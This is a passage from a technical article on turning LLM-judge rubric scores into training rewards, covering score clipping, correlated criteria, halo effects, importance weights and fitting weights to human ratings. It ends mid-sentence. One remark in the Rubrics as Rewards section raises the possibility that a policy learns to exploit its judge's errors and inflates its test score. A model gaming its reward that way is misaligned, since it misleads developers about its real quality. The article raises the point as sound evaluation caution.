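The rescaling makes G zero, but dividing a score by its gain also divides its noise by that gain. Suppose two criteria have gains of 10 and 2, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 3. After rescaling, both gains are 1, but the noise is 0.3 on the first criterion and 1.5 on the second. Before rescaling, the second criterion had little influence, which was appropriate because the judge could barely tell success from failure on it. With equal gains, the unreliable second score has as much influence as the reliable first one and five times as much noise.

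Converting every score to a yes or no did far worse, at 31.41% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, even though it makes every correct verdict count the same. With yes-or-no scores, the judge still makes mistakes, and many answers tie.

Even when a rubric's weights are correct by definition, multiplying a judge's scores by them may not recover the ranking they define. PointRubric gives its hard criteria a weight of 3 and its soft ones a weight of 1. In a separate test set, the correct order is the one given by the total score under these weights. Across two judges and five ways of combining the scores, the official weights gave a better ranking than equal weights in four of the ten cases, a worse one in four and an equally good one in two.

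### Clipping extreme scores

The remedy that the researchers propose, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the gains unequal but limits how far one criterion can separate two answers. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Pool the scores of all answers on all criteria and sort them.
2. Try every way of splitting the sorted list into a low and a high cluster. Keep the split for which the scores lie closest to their own cluster's median, measured by the sum of absolute distances.
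3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one. Scores in between stay as they are.
4. Take the weighted average of the clipped scores.

Suppose answer P scores −4, 3 and 4 on three criteria, and answer Q scores 12, −3 and −4. P meets two criteria and Q meets only one, but Q's average is higher (1.67 versus 1) because of its 12. The best split of the sorted scores (−4, −4, −3, 3, 4 and 12) is in the middle, and the medians of the two halves are −4 and 4. Clipping the scores to that range turns the 12 into a 4, which lowers Q's average to −1 and puts P ahead.

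The method needs no labels, and it recalculates the two medians for every group of rollouts, so the limits follow the judge's scores as the policy changes. It ranked more prompts perfectly than the raw scores did with both judges on both datasets. The share rose from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 42.12% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Overall, it got 1,007 of 1,964 rankings exactly right, compared with 961 for the raw scores, and 29 of the 46 extra rankings came from Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Clipping only the high scores would have got 1,004 right, so the damage in these data came mainly from single very high scores.

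The difference was larger after training. The policy was Mistral-7B, trained with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, where a separate model marks answers from 10 to 100, the policy scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. The last two figures are averages over three runs each. Training on the judge's probability of "yes", which is also bounded, gave 48.5. The standard deviations between runs were below 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But no people judged the texts, and the experiment covers one small policy on one kind of task.

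### Double counting

So far each criterion has had its own separate influence. When criteria correlate, each also shares in the influence of the others, because the covariance between criterion k and the reward is

Cov(s_k, r) = Σ_j w_j ρ_kj σ_k σ_j

where ρ_kj is the correlation between criteria k and j. Even a criterion with a weight of zero can move with the reward if it correlates with criteria that have positive weights.

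When two criteria are strongly correlated, adding their scores counts much of the same information twice. HelpSteer2's ratings of helpfulness and correctness, for example, are nearly identical. If they are combined with a third criterion unrelated to either, with all three standardised and weighted equally, helpfulness and correctness each correlate with the total at 0.88, and the third criterion at only 0.45. Each criterion has a third of the stated weight, but the rubric works much like one with two criteria weighted two to one.

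Dawes describes a decision in which the criteria's stated weights seem to have differed from their real influence. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and city policymakers cared about how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how seriously it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders. They could not agree on weights, so two researchers gave each criterion a third. The ballistics experts' ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. If the three sets of ratings had similar spreads, the equal weights put about two-thirds of the emphasis on avoiding harm and one-third on stopping power. Policymakers may have wanted that split, but the stated weights did not suggest it.

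### Halo

Scores on different criteria can correlate because good answers tend to be good in several ways. They can also do so because the judge's general impression affects every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A confident tone, for instance, might raise the scores for correctness, clarity and completeness together.

Reweighting the criteria does not remove halo if it affects them all equally. Write each score as s_k = q_k + h·g, where q_k is the quality that the criterion is meant to measure, g is the judge's general impression and h is the strength of the halo. With weights that sum to 1, the reward is

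r = Σ w_k q_k + h·g

so the impression enters with the same coefficient h whatever the weights are. Adding criteria makes its share larger. Suppose q_k and g all have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and h is 0.5. The impression then accounts for a fifth of the variance in any one criterion score, and two criteria correlate at only 0.2. In the average of eight criteria, the separate qualities partly cancel while the impression doesn't, and its share of the variance rises to two-thirds.

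Measuring halo is difficult because correlated scores can also reflect real quality. Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in what the model left unexplained. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies, giving all five scores in one response. Their halo averaged 0.26. The comparison figure for trained people was 0.15, but it came from English essays scored on different criteria. The language models narrowly showed more halo than people under a test fixed before data collection.

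Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the English essays on the criteria that the human raters had used, and analysed people and models together. The result reversed:

| English essay set | Language models, range (median) | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. The human figures also differed greatly from those Sunkavalli found when analysing the same raters without the models, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. A measure that changes this much with the choice of analysis can't be used to compare results between studies, and Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Sunkavalli had not originally planned the second comparison, and acknowledges that it might never have happened if the first had come out the other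 way.

The test of a remedy for halo is more useful to developers because it compares the same judges on the same essays. When six cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. Scoring a rubric with eight criteria this way takes eight times as many calls.

Judges that score one criterion at a time can distinguish well between criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. They measured agreement between scores on different criteria with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average alpha over the six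 pairs of criteria was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.05 for three experts and 0.45 for crowd workers, who tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria.

Low averages can hide different patterns. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance tended to agree (0.52), as did their scores for consistency and fluency (0.43). Gemma's strongest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), but the experts' scores for that pair had slightly negative agreement (−0.17). The same four weights could therefore double-count different qualities depending on who does the scoring. Alpha doesn't measure the size of this effect, because it also falls when one criterion gets lower marks than another. Gemma's fluency scores had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts' scores but a rank correlation of 0.25. Gemma scored fluency too low but still ordered the summaries somewhat as the experts did, and a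 ranking depends only on the order.

### How many independent verdicts a rubric contains

A long rubric looks reliable because errors on individual criteria should average out. How well they do depends on whether the errors are independent. The average of n independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every two errors correlate at ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That is as large as it would be with only

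n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. More judges of the same kind would not help much, since n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

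The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, according to Kohli's simulation. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the panel's accuracy to only 72.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to criteria as to judges, because it holds for any average of equally correlated errors. If one judge's errors on different criteria correlate at 0.3, averaging eight criteria reduces noise as much as averaging 2.6 independent ones, and averaging 30 only as much as 3.1. Treating Sunkavalli's halo figures as error correlations suggests that five scores from one call reduce noise about as much as 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls about as much as 3.0. These estimates are rough because the unexplained part of a score can include real quality that the statistical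 model missed.

The figure of 2.18 does not apply to a rubric's criteria. Kohli's nine models all answered the same question, so whenever two disagreed, at least one was wrong. Criteria assess different qualities, and their scores may correlate because the qualities do. Putting the correlation between scores into the formula would treat that real relationship as shared error. A rubric with nine criteria and n_eff = 2.18 could still measure nine different qualities, but the errors in its total would be about as large as if it combined only two independent judgements.

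### When the weights matter

Correlation also determines how much depends on getting the weights right. Take two criteria, X and Y, standardised and with correlation ρ between them, and compare a total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 to one with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The covariance between the totals is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8)ρ = 0.5(1 + ρ)

The variance of the first total is also 0.5(1 + ρ), and that of the second is 0.68 + 0.32ρ. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

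correlation between the totals = √( 0.5(1 + ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ) )

If the scores are normally distributed, the two totals put a fraction arccos(c)/π of answer pairs in opposite orders, where c is this correlation.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.99 | 4% |
| +0.6 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.6 | 0.64 | 28% |
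| −0.9 | 0.36 | 38% |

A fourfold difference in weight changes few rankings when more correct answers also tend to be clearer, but it reverses more than a quarter of the pairs when more correct answers tend to be less clear.

Dawes credits a 1938 paper by Wilks with showing that different weighted sums of positively correlated variables correlate highly with each other. Even for uncorrelated X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Dawes also collected four prediction problems from psychology, such as forecasting students' grades from ten measurements. On cases not used for fitting, equal weights predicted better than weights fitted by regression in three of the four. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from data. In the grades problem, predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.60 for equal weights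 and 0.57 for fitted weights. Weights chosen at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, still reached about 0.51.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates the expected loss from replacing a model's true coefficients with equal ones. Suppose the variables are standardised and uncorrelated, and their true coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing each coefficient with 0.5 produces an expected squared error equal to the distribution's variance, 0.5²/12 = 1/48. With k variables, the expected loss is k/48 of the outcome's variance. (Wainer's paper gives k/96 because the integral omits the distribution's density.) This loss is 1/13, or about 8%, of the variance the true coefficients would explain.

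Equal weights do worse when the variables are negatively correlated. If the calculation is extended to two correlated variables, the expected loss stays at 2/48, but the variance that the true coefficients explain rises with the correlation. Equal weights therefore lose about 5% of that variance at a correlation of +0.6 and 17% at −0.6. Wainer accordingly lists two conditions: the variables should be positively correlated, and each should point in the right direction.

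Answers that vary widely in quality probably meet this condition, since a confused answer is often both wrong and unclear. But the condition can fail among the best answers, even if it holds overall. An answer can reach a high total by being excellent on one criterion and only fair on the other, so among answers with high totals, those that are stronger on correctness tend to be weaker on clarity. If the two criteria are normally distributed and uncorrelated over all answers, they correlate at −0.71 among the tenth with the highest equally weighted totals. Even if they correlate at +0.6 over all answers, the correlation in the top tenth is −0.19.

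In the uncorrelated case, the totals with weights 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 correlate at 0.86 over all answers but at only 0.57 in the top tenth. The choice of weights can therefore have a large effect on which good answer ranks highest, even when it hardly affects how well the total separates good answers from bad ones. A policy that already writes well is likely to produce good rollouts that differ in their strengths, like answers A and B in the earlier example, where one was more correct and the other clearer.

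The Denver decision had the same structure. Dawes notes that only eight of the bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good in both stopping power and avoiding harm and better in one of them. With any positive weights, the top-scoring bullet would have been one of those eight. Among the eight, more stopping power always meant more risk of harm, so the weights alone determined the choice.

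## Weights set by hand or left to the judge

The simplest way to weight a rubric is to treat every criterion equally, which usually loses little when the criteria are positively correlated. But each quality's share of the total weight then depends on how many criteria the rubric's author divides it into. In a rubric with five criteria about facts and one about clarity, clarity has a sixth of the total weight. If the author splits clarity into wording, order and sentence length, its share rises to three-eighths.

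Designers who want some criteria to count more can tune the weights on a benchmark or assign them by category of importance. They can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score.

### Weights tuned on a benchmark

Two of HelpSteer2's five attributes, complexity and verbosity, describe an answer without showing whether more is better. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore searched for the weights that gave their reward model the highest score on RewardBench. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the result was

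r = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

For a 340-billion-parameter model, the search gave similar weights: 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The helpfulness weight is misprinted, and the intended value is probably 0.3.

Two sample answers from the annotation guidelines show what the negative weight does. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments, yes or no. One answer is simply "No", and the other makes the same point in a full sentence. The guidelines rate them as follows, out of 4:

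| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |

The one-word answer leads by 0.9. Without the verbosity term, it would lead by only 0.1, because the full sentence gets credit for complexity.

Verbosity was almost uncorrelated with helpfulness in the annotators' ratings, so the negative weight doesn't mean that they disliked long answers. It lowers the reward when an answer gets wordier but its scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity stay the same. The effect is modest. Judging by the spread of the human ratings, a one-standard-deviation increase in verbosity lowers the reward by 0.30, while the same increase in correctness raises it by 1.02.

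Tuning weights on a benchmark makes the model's score on that benchmark less informative. The two reward models scored 88.8% and 92.0% on RewardBench, which was also used to set their weights. Tuning can fit the weights to the benchmark's mix of chat, safety and reasoning prompts, which may differ from what a developer's users ask, although five weights are too few to encode the answers to 2,985 individual pairs.

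When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained policies on the combined score, they dropped complexity and verbosity and kept the other three weights. Even without a penalty for verbosity, the average answer shortened slightly, from 1,514 characters to 1,497, after a short run of PPO.

### Importance categories in *Rubrics as Rewards*

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares hand-set weights with a judge that does the weighing itself. Language models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer for each. Their instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion received a category and a numerical weight. For training, the researchers ignored those numbers and assigned one weight to each category by hand:

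| Category | Meaning in the instructions | Weight in the written rubric | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

For the first three categories, the training weight is the midpoint of the original range, divided by 5. The same calculation would give pitfalls a weight of magnitude 0.3, but the hand-set weight is three times as large. The pitfall weight is positive because the researchers phrased pitfalls as errors to avoid.

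Under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer to a medical question is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, a rule that a weighted sum can't express. One sample rubric concerns a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3.

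Suppose one answer recommends 400 mEq but meets every other criterion. It loses 1.0 for the wrong dose and gets 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Another answer recommends the right dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the patient's blood values, which are two important criteria. It loses 1.4 and gets 0.74, so training would favour the answer with the wrong dose.

### One overall score instead of a sum

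*Rubrics as Rewards* describes an alternative to the weighted sum, in which the judge sees all the criteria with their category labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The paper calls this method implicit aggregation and calls the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation needs one judge call per answer instead of one per criterion, and nobody has to choose numerical weights.

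The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides the two kinds of aggregation, they tried three simpler rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 based on a comparison with the reference answer
- an equally weighted sum of four general criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, which were the same for every prompt

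They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose criteria and weights come from physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over the rating without a rubric. It only slightly beat the rating based on a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

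The HealthBench result should be read with caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the test. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge's errors would also score well on the test. GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers, so the smaller gain there is harder to explain that way.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

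| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, with rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The judge gets the reference answer in the first row, while only the model that writes the rubric gets it in the second. A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as giving the judge a reference answer, and using a reference answer to write the rubric helped more. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones.

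The importance labels made no measurable difference. The policy scored 37.2% with the complete rubrics, 38.8% without the labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Chance could explain most of these differences, because what appears to be the same complete setup scored 35.9% in the previous experiment.

The researchers suggest that the pitfalls added nothing because a language model struggles to anticipate the mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the medical sample rubric and the one in the science sample both have a weight of −1. A negative weight makes sense for the medical pitfall, which describes an error (failing to mention the risks of overcorrection), but not for the science one, which describes avoiding an error.

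### Why the weighted sum may be brittle

*Rubrics as Rewards* describes fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but potentially "brittle", because good weights are hard to find. The bicarbonate example suggests one reason. Every important criterion in all 40,000 rubrics has a weight of 0.7, whatever the question, and two of them always outweigh one essential criterion. A judge that reads the whole answer could give a wrong dose more weight than missing blood values.

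The experiments used only one set of category weights for the weighted sum, so they don't test brittleness directly. Retraining with different weights would show how much the result depends on them. The two methods also differed in how the judge scored responses. For the weighted sum, it answered yes or no on each criterion separately, while for the overall rating it could give partial credit and consider things the rubric left out. Any of these differences could explain why the overall rating did better.

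In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues have a judge score weighted criteria using background material that the policy never sees. They argue that this gives the policy partial credit for what it gets right, which a single holistic score does not.

### A pairwise test with edited answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* also measured how often the judge's overall rating was higher for the better of two answers. The better answers were HealthBench responses that clinicians had approved. The researchers made the worse ones by having OpenAI's o3 model edit each approved answer, for example by removing a safety warning, adding outdated information or making the advice vague. People then checked that each edited version was plausible but worse in at least one respect. This produced 3,027 pairs.

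Judges of several sizes rated every answer from 1 to 10, with and without the rubric. The rubric raised pairwise accuracy for every judge, and smaller judges gained most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, because a judge that gives both answers the same score is marked wrong.

This test can't show whether a rubric's weights are right, because that requires pairs in which each answer is better on some criterion, and editing an approved answer to make it worse rarely produces such a pair. The test also used only overall ratings, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the weighted sum. The preferred answer was always the unedited original, so the test measures whether judges notice damage, which may differ from whether they share people's preferences between two independently written answers.

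The rubric's advantage varied with the judge used for training. With the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, policies scored 26.7% with the rubric and 22.0% without it. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

### Whether the overall verdict follows the criteria

A judge that gives one overall score may not base it on the criteria it was given. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this by collecting criterion scores and an overall verdict in the same response. Four language models served as judges, comparing answers from various models with a baseline model's on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. For each pair of answers, the judge first scored the comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question and gave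 an overall verdict. All six scores used a five-point scale.

Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores can explain. To calculate it, Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression:

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_k f_ik + ε_i

Here o_i is the overall verdict on pair i, f_ik is the score on criterion k, β_k is the weight that best fits the verdicts, and ε_i is the part left over. The explained share is

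R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

where ô_i is the regression's prediction and ō is the average verdict. If every verdict were the same weighted sum of the criterion scores, R² would be 1. If the verdicts had nothing to do with the scores, it would be close to 0. A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of every two scores. This allows for a judge that, for instance, gives credit for style only when an answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

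| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Adherence, measured as R², therefore ranged from 0.10 to 0.74, which corresponds to correlations between predicted and actual verdicts of about 0.3 to 0.86. The extra terms added little for any judge, so the weighted sum was not missing a simple interaction between criteria. Letting the two reasoning models reason before answering raised their adherence, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

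GPT-4o-mini had the highest adherence, and *Rubrics as Rewards* used it as the judge in training. That is mildly reassuring, although the tasks and criteria were different. All four judges are old and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

#### What a low figure can mean

A judge can show low adherence even if it used the criteria, because it may have changed their weights from question to question, as the instructions invited it to do. For example, a judge might base its verdict entirely on correctness for half of the questions and entirely on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread, a single regression over all questions gives each score a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of only 0.5.

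Changing weights probably can't explain the lowest figures, though, because Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If scores on individual answers are that strongly correlated, switching between correctness and style hardly changes the verdict, and R² in the example rises to about 0.97.

Formatting failures are another possible cause. When the researchers couldn't extract a verdict from a judge's response, they recorded "no preference", which weakens the relationship between scores and verdicts even if the judge's reasoning was sound. Five-point scales also lose detail through rounding.

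High adherence doesn't show that a judge used the intended weights either. A judge that based every verdict on style would have an R² of 1 if it scored style consistently. Detecting this requires the fitted weights, which showed that the judges largely ignored conciseness in their overall verdicts. Halo can also raise adherence, because if a judge's general impression determines all six criterion scores, those scores will predict its verdict well.

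The part of the judge's verdicts that the criteria don't explain matters more in training than in a leaderboard. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, a weighted sum of criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Each model's position depends on hundreds of verdicts, which cancels much of the noise in individual ones. In GRPO, an error in a single rollout's score directly affects the update.

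Low adherence may come partly from the rubric and the questions. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) used the same measure with the same four judges. They attributed the unexplained variation mainly to weaknesses in benchmark design rather than to failures of a particular judge. For example, safety is hard to score when a question raises no safety issue, and some judges often left it unscored.

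A developer using implicit aggregation can't calculate adherence from the training data, because the judge outputs only the overall rating. The developer would have to request criterion scores as well, at least on a sample, which makes the method less simple and might change the overall rating.

### Whether people can state their own weights

Setting weights by hand assumes people can say how much each quality matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The analysis covers 1,396 people and their ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

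Participants first rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of them: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the participant's values. Each participant then held about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

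Weights based on the average importance ratings would be nearly equal. Helpfulness had the highest average, 89.6, and fit with values the lowest, 54.2. Dividing each average by the total gives helpfulness 16% of the weight and fit with values 10%, while equal weighting would give every criterion 14%. Chen and colleagues therefore standardised each person's ratings separately, which leaves only that person's relative priorities.

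They then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. In the regression, a quality's weight for person i is

β_k + γ_k S_ik

where β_k is its weight for a person with average priority, S_ik is the person's stated priority, and γ_k is how much the weight rises with that priority. If people's statements match their ratings, γ_k should be positive.

The result depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They tried three measures:

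- **One text feature per quality.** For example, the number of figures and capitalised words stood in for factuality, and phrases expressing caution for safety.
- **A combination of twelve text features.** The researchers chose the weights that best predicted how other participants perceived each quality.
- **Other people's perceptions of the model.** This is how highly other participants had rated the model's answers on that quality, after a correction for those participants' own priorities.

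| Measure | Average γ, in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature per quality | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

People who gave creativity a high priority, for instance, tended to rate models higher if other people found those models creative. They did not tend to favour answers with a more varied vocabulary, the text feature for creativity. A separate test, planned in advance, also found no clear effect for the text features (0.09, standard error 0.08).

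The match with other people's perceptions was specific to each quality. When the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis. The match also remained, at 0.29, after they removed each model's general perceived quality.

#### Explanations for the mismatch

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. People may lack insight into their own judgements. The text features may be poor measures of the qualities people meant. Averages of many people's perceptions may be more reliable, or may partly reflect general quality. Finally, the weights may change with the request, so no single set describes a person.

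There is good evidence that the text features were poor measures. The features for factuality, helpfulness and safety were almost unrelated to how people perceived those qualities. Length, which was not in the survey, was a better predictor of perceived factuality. It also had the strongest association with ratings among the twelve features. An answer one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points, after accounting for the other features and the model that wrote it.

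The weights also changed with the request. Length counted for more in conversations about controversial topics and after longer prompts, while refusals counted less against a response when the topic was controversial. Weights fixed across all prompts would not reflect these changes.

People's requests for shorter or longer answers matched the weight they gave to length, but their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict that weight. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. A designer might therefore learn more from asking people how long an answer should be than how much they value helpfulness. But the program that detected these requests found only about a fifth of them, and about a quarter of its detections were wrong.

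#### Limits for setting rubric weights

The positive result concerns whole models, while a training reward has to distinguish between answers from the same model. Perceptions of the 21 models on different qualities were also highly correlated (0.92 on average). Participants described only their top-rated answer in each conversation, and only after the conversation ended, so their ratings may have influenced their descriptions. The researchers added the comparison of the three measures after writing their analysis plan, so it is exploratory.

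The analysis also measures differences between people. It can show that people who value creativity more than others also reward it more, but it can't show that a stated weight of 0.3 is the right size. If everyone overstated the importance of factuality by the same amount, γ would not change.

A judge's criterion scores may be closer to people's perceptions than the text features were, since a judge reads the whole answer. If so, stated priorities could be more useful for rubrics than the first row of the table suggests. PRISM can't show whether this is true because no judge scored its individual answers on the seven qualities.

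Stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of people's choices. A model that used the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Letting the weights on text features vary with stated priorities lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, and using perceptions of the models instead raised it by 0.02. Using past requests about length and other concrete features added 0.13 points. Replacing the shared weighted sum with a more flexible model, still the same for everyone, added 1.11 points.

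## Weights fitted to human judgements

A developer can try to infer people's weights from their verdicts on whole answers, even if they can't state those weights themselves. People evaluate a sample of answers, the judge scores the same answers on each criterion, and the developer uses a statistical fit to find the weights that best reproduce the human verdicts. The fit can use overall ratings or preference labels.

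### Regression on overall ratings

If people have rated each answer, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the squared prediction error:

Σ_i (o_i − b − Σ_k w_k s_ik)²

Here o_i is a person's overall rating of answer i, s_ik is the judge's score for that answer on criterion k, and b is a constant that accounts for any offset between the two scales. Feuer and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to a judge's own overall verdicts.

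Suppose people rate the four answers from the running example out of 10:

| Answer | Correctness, clarity | Human rating | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4 | 8 | 7.7 |
| B | 6, 9 | 7 | 6.6 |
| C | 5, 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| D | 9, 9 | 9 | 9.4 |

The best weights are 0.93 for correctness and 0.33 for clarity, with b = −1.98. Dividing each weight by their total gives 0.74 and 0.26, so A gets a higher reward than B.

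### A logistic fit to preference labels

If people have compared answers instead, the developer can put the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry model. Write d_ik for the preferred answer's score on criterion k minus the rejected answer's score, in comparison i. The weights then minimise

Σ_i −log σ(Σ_k w_k d_ik)

This is an ordinary logistic regression on score differences. It has no constant b because b would cancel out of every difference. A rater's general strictness would cancel out in the same way.

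Suppose ten people judge each of these pairs:

| First answer | Second answer | Score differences | Prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 4) | B (6, 9) | +3, −5 | 6 of 10 | 55% |
| E (7, 8) | F (9, 3) | −2, +5 | 7 of 10 | 64% |
| B (6, 9) | C (5, 5) | +1, +4 | 9 of 10 | 92% |

The fitted weights are 0.76 for correctness and 0.42 for clarity, or 0.65 and 0.35 when scaled to sum to 1. A narrowly beats B because the scaled correctness weight, 0.65, is just above the threshold of 0.625. The size of the weights before scaling also affects the fit, since halving both would leave the ranking unchanged but bring every predicted vote closer to an even split.

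If some set of weights satisfies every label, no finite weights minimise the loss. In the earlier table of four preferences, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy every label. Doubling both weights makes every label more probable, and each further doubling does the same, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty, λ Σ w_k², that grows with the weights. *PReMISE* (2026) fits 1,000 human comparisons this way and chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the labels and checking the predictions on the rest.

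The Bradley-Terry model may also misdescribe how the raters choose. In that case, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the fit may not recover their real choice probabilities. For instance, if half the raters care only about correctness and half only about clarity, fitting their pooled judgements gives intermediate weights that match neither group.

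### LLM-Rubric and its rater-specific parameters

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) handles such differences by giving each rater some parameters of their own, and it replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. The texts were conversations in which an assistant answers questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The rubric had eight specific questions, about naturalness, sources and citations, redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns, and a ninth about how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.

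GPT-3.5 answered each question separately. The network received the probability of every possible answer, so it could tell a confident 3 from a 3 that narrowly beat a 2. It then calculated

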